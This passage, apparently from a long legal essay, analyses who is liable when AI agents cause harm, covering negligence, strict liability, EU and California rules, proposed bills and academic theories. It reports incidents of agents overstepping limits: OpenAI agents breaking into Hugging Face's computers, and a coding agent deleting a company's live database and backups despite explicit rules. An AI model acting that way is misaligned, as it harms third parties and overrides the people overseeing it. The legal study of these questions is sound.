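A victim of a defective product doesn't always have to prove carelessness, so product liability could help some of those ten. American courts haven't settled whether software is a product, and Judge Conway's ruling on Character.AI treated the app as a product for only some of the complaints, at an early stage of the case. Product liability applies to things a business sells or otherwise supplies, and one of the models that entered Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally, so it is hard to describe Hugging Face as the victim of a product that had reached the market.

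PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, is closer to an ordinary customer. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes how in April a Cursor coding agent running on a Claude model met a problem during routine work and tried to fix it on its own. In about nine seconds, it deleted the company's live database and backups, although PocketOS had given it explicit safety rules.

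If PocketOS sued, it would have to say which product was defective. The model did not follow the rules, the coding tool let it act without human approval, and the cloud service deleted everything without a second confirmation. PocketOS had also left a powerful credential where the agent could get it. A jury could divide the fault among the four companies, unless their contracts had already assigned the loss to PocketOS.

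To prove that the model was defective, a plaintiff would usually have to show that a safer design was available when the maker supplied it. Anthropic's figures of 80 and 30 percent are some evidence that safer models are possible, but the safer ones came later. The other common test, based on what an ordinary buyer would expect, is more promising for the plaintiff, because a buyer who writes "never delete anything without asking" expects the software to comply.

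### Vicarious liability

If a human tester at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to get a better score, Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI as the employer without having to show that OpenAI hired or supervised the tester badly. The two sides would have argued about whether the break-in was within the scope of the job, and Hugging Face would have had a decent case, because the tester was trying to complete an assigned task.

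The doctrine would suit these incidents well, but it needs a wrongdoer who is a person. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warning that an AI agent might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". He is right about cases in which everyone involved was careful, but the warning goes too far for Anthropic's tests, where a plaintiff could look for an engineer who should have checked the connection. The plaintiff would have to prove that the engineer was negligent before the company could be held vicariously liable.

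Judges could treat software like an employee for this purpose, or legislators could make companies strictly liable, but for now both are only proposals.

### California's answer to "the AI did it"

A California statute, AB 316, took effect on January 1, 2026. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously (PYMNTS, *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026).

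Under the statute, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Suppose the agent reads the wholesaler's customer records, and the wholesaler sues Ana and the purchasing company. Neither defendant can avoid liability just by saying that the software acted on its own. But Ana can still argue that nobody would expect a request for published prices to end in a break-in, and the purchasing company can still blame the developer. The wholesaler must still prove carelessness or some other wrong.

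"The AI did it by itself" and "nobody could have predicted what the AI would do" are different legal arguments, but they will be hard to keep separate in court because a defendant would use much the same evidence for both. No court appears to have decided how much of that evidence a jury may hear. The statute also covers only civil cases, so it doesn't help prosecutors prove intent.

### Europe's new product rules

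Under the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, software, including AI systems, is a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or on the supplier's servers. The main exception is free, open-source software supplied outside a business. American judges have left open whether software is a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

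Victims still have to prove a defect, the damage and a link between them, but the directive allows for the difficulty of proving how complex software failed. Judges must presume that a product was defective if:

- the company fails to hand over relevant evidence that the court has required it to disclose
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage

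Courts must presume that the defect caused the damage if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose Jana, in Hamburg, asks an AI agent to remove duplicate pictures from her computer, and it erases every photograph she has. If a court accepted that this was an obvious malfunction, the company would have to show that the product wasn't defective. The company would gain little by arguing that the system had learned the behavior by itself. The directive requires judges to consider a product's ability to keep learning, and according to its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm. In many member states, a company can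 still avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, and this defense may become popular in AI cases.

The directive wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, PocketOS or the Australian government, even if everything had happened in Europe. Only human beings can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. A patient couldn't claim merely because an agent had copied their medical records. A company can also defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, which would probably protect a developer whose prototype escaped from a test.

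### Ferguson and the talking tool

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that when companies had blamed a system for escaping human control, audit trails later showed that the system had done what someone told it to do.

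The last claim is only partly true of the known incidents. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was instructed to break into a computer, and it broke into the wrong ones. But the agent at PocketOS violated its written rules, and nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Ferguson's argument doesn't depend on the claim, though. A construction company is responsible for a crane that swings the wrong way, whether or not the crane followed the operator's controls.

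Ferguson's record suggests that he would want more than a harmful outcome before blaming a developer. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson dissented in 2024 when the FTC penalized Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. According to Brinsa, the dissent would hold a provider responsible only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use the product to break the law. Brinsa adds that no rule, statute or court decision supports the Austin remarks.

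The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to show that a practice is unfair, but it must show substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid. That is easier when an agent empties people's accounts than when it breaks into a company's servers. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the basic ban on unfair practices. It has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, but has announced no finding against them.

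### Lawsuits instead of rules

The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build". That month, AI executives at the White House signed a list of safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

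There is a reasonable case for this policy. Judges can adapt negligence law to new technology without predicting it, a flexibility Ohm praised at the hearing, and companies that expect to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it. But the threat of a lawsuit only works if victims have a good claim, and Stanciuc reports that the legal experts Bloomberg consulted doubted that they do. Ohm expects years of "confusing case law" unless Congress acts.

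Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act that would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew or should have known that their agent could hack. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent recklessly. Murphy said executives could go to jail.

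The bill would remove the need to prove that a developer intended a particular break-in. Every developer of a strong model now knows that it can hack, so most cases would depend on whether the precautions were reasonable. That is a sensible question for a civil jury but a harsher basis for a prison sentence, since American criminal law seldom punishes ordinary carelessness. Bailey had a different doubt about amending the Act, which is that computer-crime statutes are supposed to be neutral about technology.

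Hawley's fellow Republicans at the hearing mostly worried about falling behind China. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked whether China, which tightly restricts the internet, would really let rogue agents operate freely.

Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced an earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, in 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let federal and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. States could keep stronger protections. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that Hawley's proposals would set back American AI and the economy. The magazine quotes the bill as making developers liable for failing to use reasonable care, so someone harmed by a careful company's AI might still lose under that provision.

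In the House, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in the Semafor report *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. Hugging Face is one such third party. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December.

### The suit over Hugging Face

On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face incident. The suit relies on the state's computer-access statute, which Amazon also used against Perplexity. LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its AI agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and isn't asking for money. OpenAI called the breach serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit". As of early December, no court appears to have ruled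 on the suit or decided who is legally responsible for any of the 2026 incidents.

The judge may find that LASST has no right to sue, because the statute gives that right to the owners and lessees of the computers or data involved, and the break-in was at Hugging Face. If the case survives, the judge will have to decide whether OpenAI "knowingly" accessed those computers when no employee had told the agents to go there. A ruling on that word could influence federal cases too, but it wouldn't decide whether Hugging Face can recover its costs or whether an AI agent is a product.

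Winning the order might also achieve less than LASST hopes. If OpenAI's agents broke into another company afterwards, the group could ask the judge to hold OpenAI in contempt. But California judges normally punish only willful disobedience, so LASST would again have to show that a person at OpenAI had intended the break-in.

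## Which rule would work as agents need less human input?

Under much of the law, as people do less of the work, a creation tends to end up with no owner, while some person or company is usually still held responsible for a harm. Thaler said no person had invented the food container in his patent cases, and most courts left it without a patent. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents inside Hugging Face's computers, but a lawsuit followed.

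### Credit runs out before blame

Some philosophers think credit and blame work this way in general. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023), a post by the co-author of a paper on the subject, argues that people can deserve blame for an outcome they never intended if they were careless, but deserve credit only if they put in effort or show talent. Someone who sends a client a chatbot's report without reading it can be blamed for carelessness if the report is wrong, but has earned no praise if it is brilliant.

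Earp, Porsdam Mann, Liu and colleagues tested how ordinary people in four countries, including Britain, China and Singapore, assign credit and blame for work done with language models. Participants generally gave users more credit for good output from a personalized model than from a standard one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for harmful output, with a partial exception in China. British participants also blamed people more when they used any language model than when they used none. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) argues that users risk "losing on both sides" because they take full responsibility but share the credit with the software.

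Treating credit and responsibility differently is easier to justify in law because of what happens when a court assigns neither. If nobody can patent the container, anyone can make it, including Thaler. If nobody is responsible for a fire, the owner of the burned goods bears the loss. Patents and copyrights restrict what everyone else can do, so judges have good reason to ask what the owner did to deserve one. Making someone pay compensation also requires a reason, but a weaker one is enough. For example, a dog's owner may have to pay for plants the dog digs up in a neighbor's garden, but wouldn't get credit for discovering a fossil the dog digs up.

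This justification is weaker when no company will pay for trials of a drug it can't patent, because patients then lose the drug and gain little from the freedom to copy it. Thaler's argument about incentives therefore gets stronger as software does more of the inventing. But that argument supports rewarding the trials. Drug regulators already do this by protecting companies for some years from rivals that rely on their trial data, and this protection doesn't require anyone to pretend that a person conceived the molecule.

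Cohen Ganot (2025), in *Scientific Muse and Misuse*, argues that authorship and liability both depend on control, and that those who benefit from exclusive rights in a scientific paper should generally bear liability for misconduct in it. That is fair, because a lab that claims a paper can't reasonably deny responsibility for its errors, but being liable for the errors doesn't give anyone a claim to the paper.

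Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, would stop separating human and machine contributions when reasonable record-keeping can't distinguish them. The copyright would go to the person who directed and approved the work, unless clear evidence showed that the software had produced it without meaningful human direction. Businesses would pay for harm under strict liability or no-fault schemes. The copyright rule would be easy to administer, but it gives users a reason to mix their own edits with the software's, because they could lose the copyright if the record were clear.

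### The responsibility gap

The worry that harm might also leave nobody responsible is older than chatbots. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they control it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently. For example, someone who burns the house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

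Matthias thought that neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control over a machine that keeps learning to be held responsible for what it does. One of his examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses a meeting and loses a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator has changed its own settings since the sale. Engineers cannot remove all such errors, because the elevator learns by trial and error. Matthias thought society would not give up these machines and would have to find some way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

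Matthias's control condition fits blame better than legal liability. Employers pay for wrongs their employees commit, and tiger keepers pay for injuries even if the cage was well built. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes strict liability as a work-around that courts developed for complicated technology long before AI agents. People may also have had control earlier. Somebody chose to install a learning elevator, for example, and Matthias conceded in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise its dangers. Other philosophers have since distinguished culpability from the duty to explain to the public what went wrong, which even a blameless company can have.

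Matthias was right that blaming anyone would be unfair in one kind of case, where everyone took proper care and someone got hurt anyway. Even then, the law has to decide who pays for the harm.

### A fire among the pianos

Suppose Priya imports electric scooters and books her shipping through a freight company's AI agent, which runs on a model from a separate developer. The agent lists a container of spare batteries as household goods because the rate is lower. The batteries catch fire in a port warehouse and destroy $1 million worth of pianos belonging to Oskar, a dealer who has never heard of Priya, the freight company or the developer. Because Oskar lost property and not just income, the usual bar on claims for purely financial loss doesn't apply.

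The freight company could have had a specialist check the agent's cargo descriptions for $20,000 a year. The check would have cut the yearly chance of such a fire from 5 percent to 2 percent. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand explained that leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. The check lowers the expected loss from $50,000 a year (5 percent of $1 million) to $20,000. It saves $30,000 and costs $20,000, so a company that omits it is negligent.

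| | Freight company's yearly cost | Expected loss left with strangers like Oskar |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with the check | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Negligence, without the check | $50,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability, with the check | $40,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability, without the check | $50,000 | $0 |

Under either rule, the company does better by paying for the check. The rules differ over who bears the $20,000 of expected loss that remains after the check. Under negligence, Oskar bears it because the careful company owes nothing for the remaining fires, while under strict liability the company bears it.

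The liability rule also affects how much freight the agent books. Suppose the service earns $30,000 a year before the costs of the check and the fires. Under negligence, the company pays $20,000 for the check and keeps $10,000, while the fires cost other people $20,000. Under strict liability, the company would pay for both and lose $10,000 a year, so it would have to raise its prices or close.

The second row of the table assumes that the company pays for every fire, but Oskar would have to prove that the check would have prevented his. The check would have stopped three of every five fires, so there is a 60 percent chance it would have stopped this one. That is enough in an ordinary civil case, if the judge accepts statistics as proof. If the check had reduced the risk only from 5 to 3 percent, the chance would be 40 percent, and Oskar could lose no matter how cheap the check was.

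The company might also say that nobody could have foreseen software calling batteries household goods. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an Institute for Law & AI article about personal injuries, argues that a developer shouldn't escape responsibility merely because the exact path to the harm was new or obscure. California's AB 316 stops the company from arguing that the AI acted by itself, but Oskar would still have to prove carelessness.

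According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), negligence and product liability already supply the basic tools for dealing with harm from AI products. That is true for the fires the check would have prevented. Those tools help less with the other fires if the company was careful and the software was as safe as anyone could make it.

### Judging software by what it does

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that people should not escape liability or owe less care by replacing a human agent with software that has no intentions. They propose that judges presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires a human to have acted knowingly or recklessly, they would require only that the people who designed or used the program failed to take reasonable care.

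Suppose a statute doubles the damages when a shipper knowingly misdescribes cargo. It would apply if a human clerk wrote "household goods" to get the lower rate. When the AI agent wrote it, nobody knew, so on a literal reading Oskar could not get double damages. Under Ayres and Balkin's rule he could, if the company had been careless. The rule would also cover the trading system from the earlier discussion of *Quoine*, which learned to overcharge other traders without anyone at the company knowing.

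They reason that the law considers a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human freedom. A speaker who fears making an honest mistake may say nothing, but a chatbot has no such fear. The company behind the chatbot may, though, and the company pays. That drawback is tolerable for money damages. But ignoring state of mind is a poor basis for prison, because an engineer who was merely careless would be punished like one who had planned the harm.

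Ayres and Balkin's rule might not have helped Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT falsely accused of embezzlement. They would treat a false accusation like a defective product and ask whether the designers had been careless, without requiring actual malice. But the Georgia judge in his case also thought Walters had failed to show negligence.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take a narrower approach. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and formed their own strategies, and they list factors for deciding when a court should treat such conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. They think this serves the practical purpose of legal personhood without granting AI that status.

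### The AI agent as an employee

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, compares an AI agent to an employee who can never pay for the damage they cause. When an employee can't pay, the employer does, and Lior would likewise make whoever controls the AI agent pay, even when that party is not at fault. She favors this partly because it makes companies consider how much they use their agents as well as how carefully they use them.

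A judge who took the comparison literally would ask whether a human clerk would have been careless to make the same booking. If the agent saw the word "batteries" and chose the cheaper category, the freight company would owe Oskar $1 million even if the company had paid for the check. If the supplier had told a lie about the contents that would have fooled any clerk, Oskar would get nothing. Lior's version is stricter. She argues that nobody else has to have done wrong first, since everybody knows that software can't be liable.

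She also drops the limit that protects employers from liability when employees act for their own purposes, arguing that AI agents have no purposes of their own. That was easier to accept in 2020 than after the Hugging Face break-in. Without the limit, the rule covers everything an agent does, so it is in effect strict liability.

The harder problem is identifying the employer. Lior's candidates include the owner, operator, designer, trainer and programmer. In her example, a security robot at a shopping mall runs over an infant. The mall would normally be liable because it sent the robot on patrol and could monitor it. If the designer knew about the malfunction but hadn't updated the software, the designer would share the liability. Under joint and several liability, each would owe the victim the whole sum.

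Lior warns that a company may be able to insure against liability for someone else's wrong but not against some kinds of liability that the law treats as the company's own. Since an AI agent can't commit a legal wrong, any liability for what it does is the company's own. A statute adopting her rule would have to say that insurers may cover it.

### Strict liability for developers

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that no one might be liable for an AI agent's wrongs, wants strict liability for companies that develop and deploy advanced AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he explains that these companies now impose risks on outsiders without paying for them. He also thinks strict liability is easier for judges to apply, because they wouldn't have to decide what reasonable care requires in a field they don't know.

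His best argument concerns precautions that aren't yet standard. Suppose an engineer at the freight company thinks of a $5,000 filter that would cut the remaining risk from 2 percent to 1 percent. No competitor uses one, so a jury probably wouldn't find the company careless for leaving it out. The company would gain nothing by building the filter under negligence, but under strict liability it would save $10,000 in expected payments.

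Under this rule, Oskar could sue the model's developer, although the developer had no say over the check. If he could sue only the developer, the freight company would have less reason to pay for a check. The developer would need a contract that passed the cost along, which a large developer could probably get. It makes more sense to start with the company that deployed the agent, and to add the developer when the model itself was the problem.

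Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) raises the main objection, that many successful American technologies developed with limited exposure to lawsuits, including COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and, above all, software. These examples deserve serious attention, but they don't show that liability would have stopped any of the technologies. Legislators may also have protected some of them because they already wanted them. Weil answers that strict liability discourages a product only when its risks exceed its expected benefits, and that a government that wants more of something should subsidize it openly. This answer is weaker when a product does a great deal of good that its maker can't charge for.

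*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) takes the opposite approach. Developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies under government supervision, and certification would protect them from liability when customers misuse their models. Oskar's claim should survive because Priya didn't misuse anything, but the developer's lawyers would surely examine her instructions.

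Insurance can spread the cost of a warehouse fire, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would therefore award punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into joining, and 100 of them suffer harm worth $100,000 each. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would get $20 million in punitive damages. Weil also considers sending part of such awards to a safety fund.

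American judges would probably resist Weil's plan. The punitive damages in his example are 200 times the compensation, and in *Benavides* three states have asked an appeals court to cap punitive damages at three times compensation. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness. Weil admits that his plan fails if a catastrophe comes without any near misses first.

Weil was answering van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who saw lawsuits as a way to fill gaps until regulators act (*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). Ramakrishnan has since given a qualified defense of negligence as the main basis for suing developers. But *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) also calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects and supports regulation in advance, noting how much society relies on developers to discover the risks. A developer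 that studies a danger creates evidence that future victims can use in court. This discourages research more under negligence, where the evidence may decide the case, than under strict liability, where the company has to pay anyway.

### A legal person with a bank account

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the European Commission consider making some robots "electronic persons". The EU did not adopt the idea, but scholars have revived it for AI agents. Some object that software isn't conscious, but *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that corporations and trusts aren't either. Legal status is useful because it lets an entity hold assets and owe debts.

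*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes the strongest case for legal personhood, which it applies to agents that have no identifiable owner. Its example is an AI that seeks funding, pays its own server costs and keeps running after its creator dies, so a victim has no one to sue. If the agent were a legal person, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software, much as a repairer can have a ship arrested over an unpaid bill.

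A court can sell a ship, however, while a copy of a program may be worth nothing. If the freight agent were a legal person with $50,000 in its account, Oskar would get five cents for every dollar he lost. The freight company would owe him nothing more unless the statute kept it liable, in which case making the agent a legal person would add little. Companies would also have a reason to keep little money in their riskiest agents' accounts.

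Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but they acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends making the human or company that sponsors an agent liable at first, then gradually relying more on insurance and on cryptocurrency that the agent deposits as security. A deposit helps only if it is large enough. The freight agent would have to lock up $1 million to cover Oskar against a risk worth $20,000 a year, so businesses normally buy insurance instead.

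Michael Goodyear's *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests a different use for personhood. Courts would treat the AI system as the copier, so that judges could decide more flexibly whether any human shares the liability. *AI and Copyright Law*, a reply in the same publication, favors leaving responsibility with the user, without the extra step of treating the AI as the copier. The Munich judges did not need that step to hold OpenAI responsible for the song lyrics.

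### Records and empty pockets

| Rule | Who bears the remaining $20,000 | What Oskar needs from the records | If the defendant can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Strangers | What the company knew, what the check cost, and whether it would have caught this booking | He needs another careless defendant |
| Ayres and Balkin | Strangers, unless strict liability would apply to a human doing the job | The same, plus what the agent did if the rule requires knowledge | He needs another careless defendant |
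| AI agent as employee | The company, at least for mistakes a careful clerk would have avoided | What the agent did and who controlled it | Any other controller pays in full, on Lior's version |
| Strict liability | The company | That the agent's booking led to the fire | The insurer pays, if the law requires insurance |
| AI personhood | The agent, up to what it owns, then strangers | Which agent made the booking and where its money is | He bears the loss |

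Most of Oskar's evidence is in the freight company's computers. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes judging many cases by how the person and the software divided the planning, which works only if a court can reconstruct what happened. Where that evidence is missing, it accepts that strict liability serves victims better. Mukherjee and Chang doubt that this evidence can settle much, because logs record inputs and outputs, not how the software changed internally. That may not matter for Oskar, since a log showing that the agent saw "batteries" and picked the lower rate would give a jury most of what it needs.

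Legislators could apply negligence when the company kept good logs and strict liability when it didn't. A careful company would keep logs because they could save it $1 million. A careless company would gain little by not keeping them, since it would have to pay either way, though it might avoid the punitive damages that a very damaging log could bring. The EU's new product liability directive does something similar by presuming a defect when a company fails to hand over evidence.

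Jurors may misplace blame even with good records. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, including a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a loss of data. About 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that software can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the person using the AI in 27 to 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

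Suppose a jury does this to Priya, finding her 70 percent responsible and the freight company 30 percent, and she is bankrupt. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, as in *Benavides*, Oskar collects $300,000 of his $1 million in damages. Under joint and several liability, he collects the full amount from the freight company. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying joint and several liability to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect victims when blame is misplaced or a user is bankrupt, but it wouldn't help Oskar if everyone had been careful.

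Strict liability for the company that deploys the agent, backed by compulsory insurance, looks like the best of these rules for harm to strangers as people do less. It depends least on records and doesn't require finding a careless human. Customers are in a different position because they can bargain over who takes the risk. Weil would also require more insurance for systems with more dangerous abilities, so a developer who couldn't convince an insurer or find enough capital couldn't release the system.

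Insurance could also provide some of the incentive to take care that negligence law provides. If an insurer added a quarter to the expected loss for its own costs, it would charge the freight company $25,000 a year with the check and $62,500 without it. The company would save $37,500 in premiums by spending $20,000 on the specialist. But the insurer would have to know both probabilities, and for an AI agent released six months ago, the first premiums would be partly guesswork.
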